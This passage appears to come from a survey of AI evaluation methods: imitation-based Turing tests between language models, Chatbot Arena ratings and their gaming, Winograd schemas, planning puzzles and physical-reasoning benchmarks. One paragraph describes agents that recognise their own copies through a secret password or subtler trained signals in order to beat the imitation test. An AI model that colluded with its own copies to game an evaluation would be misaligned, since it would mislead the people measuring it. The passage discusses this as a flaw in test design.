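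*Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* changes both the judge and the target. Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, start with any two systems that can exchange messages, A and B. A copy of B is the judge. Half the time its hidden witness is another copy of B, and half the time it is A, with instructions to imitate B. If *p*(A, B) is the probability that the judge is right, then

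A ≥ B when *p*(A, B) ≤ 1/2 + ε

where ε is a small margin that the tester chooses. In words, A counts as at least equal to B if B can hardly tell A's imitation from the real thing. The definition comes from cryptography and is close in spirit to Shieber's interactive proof.

For example, GPT-5.4 imitated Claude Opus 4.6 in 40 games, and Opus never caught it. Opus also recognised a real copy of itself 39 times out of 40, so *p* is the average of 0% and 97.5%, or about 0.49. GPT-5.4 therefore passes even with ε set to zero. When Opus imitated GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 caught it 39 times out of 40 but recognised a real copy of itself in only 7 games out of 39, so *p* is about 0.58. Opus fails if ε is 0.05 and passes if it is 0.1. GPT-5.4 was evidently biased towards suspicion, since it judged nearly every witness to be an impostor, including most copies of itself.

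### When the comparison gives a ranking

A ranking requires the comparison to be transitive, so that if A ≥ B and B ≥ C, then A ≥ C. This may not hold when the comparison is based on imitation. Even if A can imitate B and B can imitate C, A has only shown that it can fool B, and C may ask questions that B did not ask.

Mitropolsky and colleagues proved that transitivity follows if each imitation matches its target almost perfectly in every possible conversation. Nobody can check every conversation, so they also proved a weaker result. It applies if B, when acting as a judge, sometimes asks its witness to imitate C and then questions the witness just as C would. If B does this with probability ζ, then A ≥ C holds with the margin

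ε = α/ζ + β + γ + δ

Here α is the margin in A's comparison with B, and β is the margin in B's comparison with C. γ measures how far B's judging differs from C's, and δ allows for cases where being told to play B first makes A's imitation of C harder to catch than a direct imitation. Suppose α is 0.02 and the last three terms add up to 0.08. If B plays C's part half the time, the margin is 0.12. If B does so only a tenth of the time, the margin is 0.28, more than half the maximum of 0.5, so we learn little about A.

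Current models aren't trained to play this kind of nested game, and Mitropolsky and colleagues don't claim that the models meet the conditions. In their experiment, the comparison was transitive just under 60% of the time with ε set to zero. They therefore ranked the models by average score, much as chess players are rated even though A may beat B, B beat C, and C beat A.

### Nine models imitating each other

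Nine models available in late April 2026 played 2,160 games. Each ordered pair among GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played 40 games, and every other pair played 25. The judge could send up to 40 messages but never needed more than about ten.

A model's fooling score is the share of games in which it convinced other models that it was one of them. Its judging score is its accuracy as a judge, with real copies and impostors weighted equally. The Turing score is the average of the two. The last two columns give the models' ranks on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines ordinary benchmarks, and on Arena, which is based on people's votes.

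| Model | Fooling | Judging | Turing score | Benchmark index rank | Arena rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 2 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 4 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 6 | 6 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 5 | 3 |
| Mistral Large | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 7 | – |
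| Qwen3 32B | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 8 | 7 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 9 | 8 |

The Turing score's rank correlation with the benchmark index is 0.97, which is high for a test with no fixed questions. Its correlation with Arena is 0.83 across the eight models that appear on both. Much of this agreement comes from placing the weakest models at the bottom, which is easy. Among the top six models, the correlation falls to 0.89 with the index and 0.60 with Arena.

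Either score alone tracks the benchmark index less closely than their average does. The fooling score correlates with the index at 0.73 and the judging score at 0.78. DeepSeek fooled others more often than Gemini or Opus did, and GPT-5.4 was the best imitator but a poor judge. The average agrees with the index almost perfectly, but with only nine models, this may be partly luck.

### Why the target matters

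The earlier example of the imaginary systems Ash, Birch and Cedar suggests why imitating a stronger agent might track capability. Cedar can imitate Birch by getting a few sums wrong and claiming not to know Finnish, but Birch can't imitate Cedar because it would have to write the paragraph in Finnish. A system can hide an ability it has, but it can't produce results that require an ability it lacks, as long as the judge asks for those results and can check them.

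Scores stop rising at the human level when the target is a human, but when the target is another machine, the highest possible score increases each time a stronger model joins. The judge usually becomes harder to fool too. Opus detected Gemini's imitation 40% of the time after one question but 90% after three or more. Ministral, the smallest model, rarely detected Gemini regardless of the number of questions.

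This argument depends on judges testing ability, but most of them also looked for mannerisms. Among the games with a question the researchers could classify, 63% included at least one on a subject such as mathematics, logic or science, and 89% included at least one about the witness's identity, style or similar habits. Only 7% included a subject question without one about identity, style or habits. These judges still tested ability far more than human judges usually do.

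The researchers checked how much style mattered by telling some judges to ignore it and test substance instead. Opus had caught Qwen, a much weaker model, in 24 of 25 games. Under the new instructions it caught Qwen in only 7 of 25, and its success against Gemini fell from 55% to 4%. When also told to choose difficult questions, it caught Qwen in 15 games and Gemini in 5. Most of the other results didn't change much, and rewording the original instructions made little difference. But a good measure of capability should easily separate Opus from Qwen on substance alone, and these games often didn't.

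A capable model may also fail to imitate another simply because it is unfamiliar with that model's responses. In one variant, the imitator first questions a copy of its target. This made Gemini's imitation of Opus almost undetectable, but some imitations got worse. In the transcripts the researchers read, the imitator sometimes exaggerated what it had learned into a caricature. The overall ranking hardly changed.

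Developers could also exploit the test. Mitropolsky and colleagues describe an agent that asks for a secret password known only to its own copies, so no outsider can pass for it, however capable. Letting imitators question a copy first defeats this trick, but a developer could presumably train a model to recognise itself by subtler signals. The scores also depend on which models take part, so a score of 0.7 in one group can't be compared with 0.7 in another. The test isn't limited to measuring human-level ability and doesn't rely on gullible human judges, but it still rewards style to some extent.

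### Votes for the better answer

Adding more human judges wouldn't by itself fix the Turing test. An online game called Human or Not collected over 10 million conversations in its first month, as Di Maio and colleagues recount, but players still had to judge whether their partner was human. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley opened in 2023, instead type any request and compare answers from two anonymous models. They can vote for the better answer, call it a tie or reject both. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast more than 240,000 votes, in over 100 languages.

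Di Maio and colleagues point out that people can prefer a model that is obviously not human. Cedar no longer has to make arithmetic mistakes to seem human, and a witty refusal to answer is less likely to win when a good answer appears beside it. Developers also can't prepare for a fixed list of questions, because visitors bring their own requests.

The site turns votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each system *i* a rating *R* and assumes that

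P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R_j* − *R_i*)/400))

Suppose Cedar wins 60 of 100 votes against Birch, and Birch wins 75 of 100 against Ash. Cedar's odds against Birch are 60 to 40, or 1.5, so its rating should be higher by 400 × log₁₀(1.5), or about 70 points. Birch's odds against Ash are 75 to 25, or 3, so its rating should be about 191 points higher. If Ash's rating is set at 1,000, Birch gets 1,191 and Cedar 1,261. The model then predicts odds of 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 for Cedar against Ash, or 82% of the votes, before anyone has compared them. If Cedar won only 70%, a computer would adjust all three ratings to find the best overall fit.

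The calculation assumes that one number can represent how much people like a system, but that number doesn't show why they like it. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, who helped to run the site, measured the effect of style in *Does Style Matter?* (2024). They added differences in length, headings, bold type and lists to the statistical model to estimate how much each affected the vote. Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 or less for each kind of formatting. If two answers were otherwise equal, one standard deviation of extra length would raise a system's share of the vote from 50% to about 56%, equivalent to roughly 43 rating points.

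GPT-4o mini fell in the ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose when style was held constant. The correction probably makes the ranking a better guide to capability, but some long answers win because they contain more useful information, and the correction can't fully separate that from padding. It also adjusts only for the features that were measured, which don't include flattery or a friendly tone.

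In April 2025 Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick with an Arena rating of 1,417, which put it in second place, but the rating belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation. That version wrote long, chatty answers full of emojis. The model that Meta released came 32nd when Arena's operators tested it. They said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and they changed their rules. A persona prompt made a similar difference for GPT-4.5, but Meta had tuned the model itself instead of only changing its instructions.

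Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the problem went well beyond one company. They found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4, and that providers were allowed to withhold all but their best result. Publishing only the highest score inflates a model's rating even if the variants are equally good. If each rating had a random error of about 10 points, the highest of 27 would be about 20 points too high on average. New votes after release would correct that error, but the provider would still have learned which style voters like.

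They also estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30%. In one of their experiments, training on such data raised a model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on Arena-Hard, an automated benchmark built from the site's requests.

The operators replied that any provider could test models before release, that they had published this policy, and that testing helped developers find out what people prefer. They also objected, fairly, that Arena-Hard uses a language model as its judge, so the gain on it didn't show how much a model would rise with human voters. Their defence of private testing is weaker, because helping developers find out what voters prefer makes a high rating less informative about anything else.

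The site, now called Arena, was still one of the standard rankings in 2026, and Mitropolsky and colleagues used it to check their own. Arena's ranking matched the benchmark index for the weakest models but put Grok 4.20 third instead of fifth and GPT-5.4 fourth instead of second. These differences don't show which ranking was right, since people may value things that benchmarks don't measure. But voters can reward only the differences they notice. Most people can tell which of two letters reads better, but few will check a long proof or run a large program before they vote, so two models can look equal to them when only one is right.

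## The Winograd Schema Challenge and common sense

In 2011 Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed replacing the Turing test with a set of questions that each ask what a pronoun refers to. Each question has one right answer, so scoring requires no judges or voters. People answer the questions easily, but Levesque expected that a machine would need common sense, meaning everyday knowledge of how objects and people behave. By the end of 2019 a program could answer 90% of them. In 2022 two of the challenge's designers concluded that this success had not shown common sense.

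### One word, two answers

In *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern (2012) objected that a machine in a Turing test has to deceive, because it needs a false identity to answer questions such as how tall it is. Free conversation also leaves room for evasion, as the Loebner contests had shown, and two judges could disagree about the same transcript. In a multiple-choice test, a program that dodges a question gets it wrong.

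The best-known example of a Winograd schema is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." The program has to say whether the trophy or the suitcase is too big. Grammar allows either answer, but an object fails to fit when it is larger than the space inside the container, so the trophy must be too big. If "small" replaces "big", the answer becomes the suitcase by the same knowledge, because only the container can be too small.

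A pair of sentences like this is called a Winograd schema, after Terry Winograd. His 1972 thesis contained a pair about councillors who refuse demonstrators a permit, either because "they" feared violence or because "they" advocated it.

Any rule that ignores the changed word gets only one sentence in each pair right. For example, a program that always picks the nearest noun will choose the suitcase both times, so it will be right about "small" and wrong about "big". The test uses one sentence from each pair, picked at random, so such a program should score about 50%. On a test of 50 questions, a program that guesses has about two chances in a billion of reaching 90%.

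A program might still succeed by looking almost only at the changed word, so the designers added rules to prevent this. They rejected a sentence about women who stop taking pills because they are "pregnant" or "carcinogenic", since pills can't be pregnant. They also rejected one about a racing car passing a school bus because it was going so "fast" or "slow". Both vehicles can go fast, but the word "fast" appears near racing cars much more often, so they changed the car to a delivery truck. They called a schema "Google-proof" if no obvious count of words in a large body of text would reveal the answer.

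Both answers also had to be obvious to an untrained adult. "Frank was pleased when Bill said that he was the winner" fails this rule, because Frank might be pleased whether he or Bill had won. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the schemas, managed about three an hour, and the published collection never grew far beyond 150.

Levesque and colleagues expected a successful program to need explicit knowledge of space, time, emotions and social life, but they were willing to accept one that relied on statistics drawn from large collections of text if that worked better.

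### Several tests in place of one

Eugene Goostman's supposed pass in 2014 made the search for a replacement more urgent. Gary Marcus recalls in Scientific American that Francesca Rossi, then president of the organisation behind a leading AI conference, read his proposal for a test based on television programmes and offered to help. They recruited the roboticist Manuela Veloso, and in January 2015 the three held a workshop called "Beyond the Turing Test" in Austin, Texas.

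About 50 researchers met and agreed that different kinds of intelligence need different tests, according to Nautilus' *Goodbye, Turing Test; Bring on the Turing Decathlon*. Besides the pronoun questions, they suggested having machines explain what is happening in pictures and videos or sit school exams. In the "IKEA Challenge", a robot would follow written instructions and help a person put furniture together.

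Some proposals still tested whether a machine could seem human. Jia You (2015), writing in Science, described one in which a person and a machine would each operate a robotic arm while talking about it, and a judge would rate how human the machine's performance was. Another would put machines into working groups and see whether their teammates overlooked that they weren't human. The organisers planned to choose three to five competitions from the list and hold trials by early 2016.

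Marcus, Rossi and Veloso (2016), in *Beyond the Turing Test*, justified these "Turing Championships" by arguing that intelligence has many dimensions, so no single test could measure it definitively. Adams, Banavar and Campbell (2016), in *I-athlon*, proposed a series of events modelled on the decathlon. A series can show that a machine reads well but sees badly. Each event still has to measure the ability it is named for, however, and this problem first arose with the pronoun questions.

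### The 2016 contest

The speech-software company Nuance offered $25,000 to any program that scored at least 90% in two rounds and came within five percentage points of human performance. The contest took place in New York in July 2016. Because schemas are slow to write, the first round used 60 ordinary pronoun questions, mostly from books. One came from a children's story in which a donkey wishes a wart on its leg would disappear, "and it did".

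Four teams entered six programs in the first challenge. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, in *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16*, reported a best score of 58% and a worst of 32%, while human volunteers had scored above 90%. The best score on the original run was 48%, but unexpected punctuation in the input file had spoiled a handful of questions for one team, and two of its programs reached 58% with a corrected file.

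Even 58% was weak evidence of any ability. Some questions had more than two possible answers, so guessing would score about 45%, as Walsh notes. If six programs had guessed at random, the best would have scored 58% or more about one time in eight. No program qualified for the second round, so none was tested on an actual Winograd schema.

*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) adds that most of the other entrants had given their programs only the knowledge needed for the published examples, which did not help with new ones. Charles Ortiz, one of the organisers, told IEEE Spectrum that a convincing winner would have demonstrated "a significant amount of commonsense knowledge". The contest was not held again.

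### From 58% to 90%

Language models improved results on the challenge within about three years. A model trained to predict text can replace the pronoun with each candidate and choose the sentence with the higher probability. "The trophy is too big" should be more probable in that context than "the suitcase is too big". Developers can also fine-tune a model by training it further on questions of the same kind.

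In *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) suspected that rising scores overstated what the models understood. They paid people online to write 77,000 new questions, and other workers approved about 53,000 of them. The researchers set some aside to fine-tune a language model called RoBERTa, then used it to turn each remaining question into a list of numbers. They trained 64 simple classifiers on random samples of these lists. If more than three-quarters of the classifiers could correctly answer a question they hadn't trained on, its wording probably gave the answer away. The researchers removed the most predictable of these questions and repeated the process until about 12,000 remained.

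One rejected pair described William, who could climb only beginner walls, and Jason, who climbed advanced ones, and asked who was "weak" in one version and "strong" in the other. No single word reveals the answer, but a program can find it by matching negative descriptions with negative words.

People scored 94% on the filtered questions. RoBERTa scored 79.1% after training on about 41,000 examples, but the best score with only 800 examples was 59.4%. Although WinoGrande was built to expose shortcuts, training on it also raised RoBERTa's score on the original schemas to 90.1%, above the contest's 90% mark.

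The table follows the two question sets. Its figures for GPT-4 and Gemma 2 come from *WinoWhat* (2025), and the others from Kocijan and colleagues.

| System | Year | Fine-tuned on similar questions | Original 273 questions | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trinh and Le's language models | 2018 | No | 63.7% | – |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | No | 70.7% | – |
| BERT | 2019 | Yes | 72.5% | – |
| RoBERTa | 2019 | Yes | 90.1% | 79.1% |
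| GPT-3 | 2020 | No | 88.3% | 77.7% |
| UNICORN | 2021 | Yes | – | 91.3% |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | No | – | 87.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2024 | No | – | 83.7% |
| People | 2015, 2019 | – | 92% (on about half the set) | 94% |

GPT-4 scored lower on WinoGrande than UNICORN, an older model that its developers had trained on WinoGrande and other common-sense questions. GPT-4 could do far more than UNICORN, so ranking them by this score would put them in the wrong order. Coaching had a similar effect on win rates in the Turing test, although training for WinoGrande at least made the answers more accurate.

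### Shortcuts and contamination

Some of the original questions could be answered by word association, which the designers' rules prohibited. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired or removed. People repair roofs much more often than trees, so a system could link "repaired" to the roof without understanding the sentence. Kocijan and colleagues report that annotators in a 2018 study found 37 such questions among the 273.

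The 37 questions that can be answered by association can't account for the high scores by themselves. A program that got all 37 right and guessed the other 236 would average about 57%. To reach 90%, it would need to get almost nine in ten of the others right. A large model may, however, have learned subtler associations that the annotators missed.

Contamination is harder to rule out because the questions had been online for years and some popular training sets overlapped with the test. A version of the test made for one well-known group of benchmarks used many of the 273 questions for training, and another training set contained nearly identical copies of six. In a 2021 study discussed by Kocijan and colleagues, Elazar and colleagues blamed the apparent progress on lax scoring, leftover clues in the wording and leaks of this kind. When they corrected for these, the models' scores fell significantly.

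The scoring method can greatly affect a program's result. If a program gets credit only for answering both halves of a schema correctly, guessing earns 25% instead of 50%, and always choosing the first noun earns nothing. WinoGrande's filter made this stricter scoring impossible for many questions, because it often removed one sentence of a pair and kept the other. Kocijan and colleagues found that 56% of the questions left after filtering were unpaired. They also found some that a program could answer by simple association, such as one asking whether a man with bipolar disorder or a man with anxiety had "terrible nerves".

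Leaked questions were probably not the main reason for RoBERTa's success, however. It scored 85.6% on 145 questions that had not been public. That is 4.5 points below its score on the public set, a gap small enough to be due to chance. RoBERTa had evidently learned to handle new questions of this type, but it is less clear how much else it had learned. *WinoWhat* cites a 2020 study in which models did worse when researchers changed a sentence's tense or replaced a word with a synonym.

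### Why the designers changed their minds

Davis and Morgenstern, who had helped to design the challenge, wrote the 2022 assessment with Marcus, Vid Kocijan and Thomas Lukasiewicz. They accepted that machines had largely beaten the challenge, and concluded that they had been wrong to assume that a machine must use common sense to answer these questions because people do.

Researchers wanted to know whether a model could use the same knowledge in other tasks. The facts that settle the trophy question also help someone load a van, follow a film about packing or program a robot to fill boxes. A system that chooses the right noun may still be unable to do any of these. Models that answered correctly often failed to pick the right explanation for their answer.

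The questions also covered too little, so even a perfect score on flawless schemas would have left most of common sense untested. They touched on space, objects and relationships but hardly at all on farming or knitting, and only one required reasoning about what one person thinks another believes.

Several people had predicted this. In a 2011 email to Davis, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called Winograd's sentence "just one type of example among thousands of types" and predicted that engineers would find clever tricks for that type alone. The language researcher Ed Hovy thought a smart graduate student could probably solve the challenge, and Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first system to do much better than chance.

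### The case for the later models

The 2022 assessment is less persuasive about newer systems. Elazar and colleagues studied models trained on similar questions, and Kocijan and colleagues admit that this analysis doesn't cover models that succeed without such training. GPT-3 had already scored 88.3% without it.

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, tested 24 models on 200 of the original questions. They removed five bad ones and checked every remaining error by hand. Of the 195 questions left, Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed three (a score of about 98%) and OpenAI's o1, at its high setting, missed five (about 97%). People scored 92% in the 2015 test, although the two sets of questions weren't identical.

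More capable models also tended to make fewer mistakes. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is smaller than Sonnet, missed 31 questions. GPT-4o missed 10 or 12, depending on the version, against 27 for GPT-4o mini. Mistral's large model missed 11 and its small one 39. This is the pattern expected from a proxy for capability, but larger models also tend to memorize more of their training text, so it doesn't show whether the models understood the questions or remembered the answers.

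The same models' results on other tasks are better evidence. Vendrow and colleagues also cleaned up tests of arithmetic, logic, reading comprehension and understanding tables. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average error rate across these tests and the pronoun questions was about 1%. This partly answers the worry that a model might be able to resolve pronouns and do little else, although the other tests also used short written questions.

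The remaining errors could be strange. In one question, someone stirs coffee with a pen and regrets it because "it got full of ink". Most of the models answered that "it" was the pen rather than the coffee. Pens are normally full of ink, so this looks like the kind of word association that the design rules were supposed to defeat. The error also suggests that models don't necessarily memorize the answer to a published question.

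The best of these models pass by the standard that Levesque and colleagues set in 2012, which judged behaviour and allowed any method. It would be unfair to fail them now for having learned from text. It is fair to object that they might not be able to use the knowledge elsewhere, but that has to be tested for each system, and the failures of 2022 don't settle it for later ones. The models of 2025 probably did have much of the common sense that the schemas require. The evidence for this comes more from their performance across many tasks than from the schemas, which by then could hardly distinguish the best models.

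New questions would help with contamination. Davis wrote 60 more schemas in 2015 and was still withholding them from publication in 2022. To test a wider range of common sense, Kocijan and colleagues suggest asking a system to discuss a long document in its own words or carry out an unfamiliar task from spoken or written instructions. However, free-form answers are much harder to grade and may require the human judges that Levesque hoped to avoid.

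## Planning puzzles and simulated physical worlds

A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. A program can check a plan by working through its steps, whereas most free-form answers need a person to grade them. Conversation is a poor guide to planning ability because a plan can sound sensible and still fail partway through. It is an even poorer guide to how well a system can do tasks that require looking and moving.

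Until late 2024, language models failed almost every block-stacking puzzle once researchers gave the blocks and actions misleading names. Three leading models also did worse than young children in a simulated room. By 2026, the language model that planned best lost only about 6% of its score when researchers replaced the names with random strings. The evidence about physical common sense is harder to interpret, partly because a model's performance in a simulated world depends so much on its controls.

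### Stacking blocks

In *PlanBench*, Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022) objected that common-sense questions can't show whether a model is planning or recalling something it has read. They therefore borrowed puzzles from competitions for planning programs. In the best-known puzzle, a hand stacks coloured blocks on a table. It can hold only one block at a time and can lift only a "clear" block, meaning one with nothing on top.

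In one problem, the blue block sits on the orange block, and the red and yellow blocks are on the table. The goal is to have the orange block on the blue one. This takes four steps:

| Step | Must already be true | Becomes true | Stops being true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstack blue from orange | Blue is on orange, blue is clear, hand is empty | Hand holds blue, orange is clear | Blue is on orange, blue is clear, hand is empty |
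| Put down blue | Hand holds blue | Blue is on the table, blue is clear, hand is empty | Hand holds blue |
| Pick up orange | Orange is on the table, orange is clear, hand is empty | Hand holds orange | Orange is on the table, orange is clear, hand is empty |
| Stack orange on blue | Hand holds orange, blue is clear | Orange is on blue, orange is clear, hand is empty | Hand holds orange, blue is clear |

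The checking program starts with a list of every fact that is true at the start. For each step, it confirms that the required facts are on the list, then adds and removes facts as the table specifies. If a required fact is missing, the plan fails. A plan that began by picking up the orange block would fail immediately, because that block isn't clear. After the last step, the program checks whether the goal is on the list.

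Any plan that works gets full credit. In another problem, GPT-4 moved a block unnecessarily and took six steps instead of four, but its plan still passed. A separate task in the benchmark requires the most efficient plan.

A program can also write the block problems, whereas people had to write Winograd schemas by hand. Researchers can therefore produce as many new problems as they like, at any difficulty.

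### The same problem in disguise

Even a new block problem uses familiar words, because a model's training text will have included a lot about blocks, hands and tables. PlanBench therefore includes versions that rename the actions and conditions. In one, picking up a block becomes "attack", unstacking becomes "feast", putting down becomes "succumb" and stacking becomes "overcome". A clear block has "province", an empty hand is "harmony", and a block on top of another "craves" it.

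The problem above now starts with object b craving object c, and the goal is for c to crave b. The solution is to feast b from c, succumb b, attack c and overcome c from b. The instructions give the requirements and effects of each action, so a reader needs no other knowledge. An ordinary planning program handles both versions the same way.

Language models did not. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati tested models on 600 problems with three to five blocks. The two o1 models were OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

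| Model | Plain names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 63% | 1% |
| o1-mini | 57% | 19% |
| o1-preview | 98% | 53% |

The older models did slightly better on the disguised problems when given a solved example, but none reached 5%. On the plain problems, o1-mini scored lower than Llama, but it solved far more of the disguised ones.

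Even o1-preview solved only 24% of 110 plain problems that had up to 20 blocks and needed at least 20 steps. When the researchers made 100 of the small problems impossible, it correctly identified 27 as impossible and produced a full plan for 54.

### What the drop implies

A model might fail a disguised problem only because the strange words hide that the problem is about blocks. To test this, the researchers gave GPT-4 a key translating every strange word back into plain English. With the key, GPT-4 solved 10% of the disguised problems, compared with about a third of the plain ones. If the names had been the only obstacle, the two scores should have been close. Translating in both directions creates extra chances for mistakes, but the result suggests that much of GPT-4's success on the plain problems had depended on familiar wording.

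However, a model that really plans could still lose some points when the names change. It helps to know that a block can't move while another sits on it, and a person would use that knowledge too. Misleading words can also distract a model. In *EvoPlan* (2026), the open model Qwen3-32B had more trouble with misleading English names than with gibberish, because the misleading names made its reasoning much longer. So a fall from 63% to 1% is good evidence that a model depends on wording, but a fall of a few points isn't.

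The newest models show much smaller drops. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp wrote 360 new problems for *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), which includes models from 2026. The problems covered eight domains, including block stacking, deliveries and the box-pushing game Sokoban. Some had hundreds of blocks and needed more than 1,000 steps. In the disguised versions, random strings replaced every name.

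| System | Plain names | Random names | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 59% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 74% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 87% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 94% |
| Scorpion Maidu, a planning program | 234 | 234 | 100% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it often recognised disguised domains, such as Sokoban, from the structure of their rules. It did this in four of the eight domains, so memory of similar problems could have helped there. But it kept 95% of its score in the four domains it never recognised and 93% in the others, which is strong evidence that memorised wording was not the main reason for its success. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) likewise found that Gemini 3 Pro still produced plans close to the shortest possible when the blocks had lost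 their physical meaning.

Solving a disguised puzzle takes a lot of computation. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026), GPT-4.1's score fell from 92% on ordinary block puzzles to 18% on renamed ones. The reasoning model QwQ-32B did well on the renamed puzzles, but typically wrote 15,000 to 20,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to solve each one.

### Planning ability and general capability

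A program can score perfectly on a planning test without having general ability. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all 600 PlanBench problems, plain and disguised, in about a quarter of a second each, but it can do almost nothing else. Planning scores are therefore evidence of general ability only for systems that were not built for planning, which is similar to the rule Gonçalves wanted for the Turing test.

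The score also depends on the harness, the software around a model during a test, such as its tools, memory and instructions. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5.4 on PlanBench's disguised blocks problems. The model solved 33% on its own and 100% when it could translate each problem into a formal language and pass it to a planning program. Gemini 3 Flash solved 97% on its own.

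The 33% probably understates what GPT-5.4 can do. Across four kinds of PlanBench problem, it averaged 28% on its own, while the smaller and older GPT-5 mini averaged 77%. The study also used a language model to compare each answer with a reference plan, so it may have rejected plans that worked. A program that checks each step, as in the original benchmark, avoids this problem.

### Adding a body

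All of these puzzles are presented as text. In 1991 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad proposed a broader test, the Total Turing Test, in which a machine must do everything a person can do with both words and a body, including perceiving and acting. *Other Bodies, Other Minds* starts from the philosopher John Searle's argument that someone could answer questions in Chinese by following rules for arranging symbols, without understanding any of them. If so, a machine could pass Turing's "pen-pal" test without a mind. Harnad's later paper *Minds, Machines and Turing* places this robotic test above the text test in a hierarchy that begins with "toy" fragments of human ability and continues to machines whose internal workings also match a person's.

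Harnad asked for a machine that could match the abilities of an ordinary person, rather than those of Newton or Bach, over a lifetime. That would cover far more than a chat does, although the test still cannot measure ability beyond the human level.

*Peeking Behind the Screen* follows French in arguing that a rigorous text test already requires a human body and a human life, so the extra demands add nothing. The paper compares adding them to replacing a rock that no one can lift with a 25-tonne rock in a test of strength. The test would be harder, but still no one would pass. Ordinary judges are less rigorous, however, and have passed GPT-4.5, which has no body and would fail a test that required one.

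The Total Turing Test is far too broad to use as a measurement, but researchers can test parts of it. Psychologists have long used nonverbal tests to study what animals know about objects, for instance by hiding food and watching where the animals search.

### Language models in an animal laboratory

Animal-AI turns experiments on animal cognition into a computer game. An agent moves around a walled arena, collecting green and yellow balls and avoiding red ones. Larger green and yellow balls are worth more. The 900 tasks fall into ten levels, from walking up to a ball to remembering one that has rolled out of sight or using a tool to reach it. More than 60 entrants competed in 2019 without seeing the tasks in advance. According to *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023), the levels on hidden objects, counting and causal reasoning are difficult even for children.

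In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro control the agent. Each model received a picture of the agent's view, then typed commands such as "Go(5)" or "Turn(90)". The researchers chose four tasks from each level and ran every model three times on each task. In an earlier study, 59 children aged six to ten had played the same tasks.

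The models completed some tasks in the first two levels, had scattered successes in a few others and scored near zero on most of the harder ones. The children did clearly better overall. Their advantage was uncertain only at four levels where the models hardly ever succeeded. The models also never beat the ten best programs from the 2019 competition, though developers had trained those programs for this environment.

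Each model had only 12 attempts per level, so a model that failed all 12 could still have a true success rate of about 20%. The three runs of each task were also nearly repeats of each other, which makes the scores even less certain. The scores show that the children were ahead, but they are too uncertain to rank the three models.

The children had watched a two-minute video about the game, so the researchers gave the models a comparable worked example with pictures for the three easiest levels. The example made little difference overall, although GPT-4o improved enough on the third level to reach the lower end of the children's range.

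### Newer tests of physical understanding

Later tests mostly use questions about pictures and videos. *PhysBench* (2025) asks about the physical properties of objects and includes experiments in which a model helps a robotic system handle them. *PhysVista* (2026) uses real and AI-generated videos to test models in three stages: seeing what is happening, working out how objects will move, and noticing physically implausible events. It found that models were good at recognising what a video showed but weaker across the three stages together.

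Tests on real robots would come closest to Harnad's proposal. Mecattaf and colleagues chose a simulation because robots are expensive, raise safety problems and usually require a lot of extra training. A robot's failure is also hard to attribute to the language model, because the cause may be a weak grip or a bad camera.

High scores on physical questions don't necessarily imply general capability either. *PhysBrain 1.5* (2026) describes a model with 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, that averaged 72.5 on 28 tests of understanding physical surroundings. GPT-6 Astra, a far more capable general model, scored about the same. The small model had learned from videos of people handling objects, so its score probably reflects specialised training, like UNICORN's lead over GPT-4 on pronoun questions.

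### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) is a set of 544 questions that people find easy, which Google researchers wrote in groups of four close variants. In one question, the test-taker sees a picture of coffee mugs and must count those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, they must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

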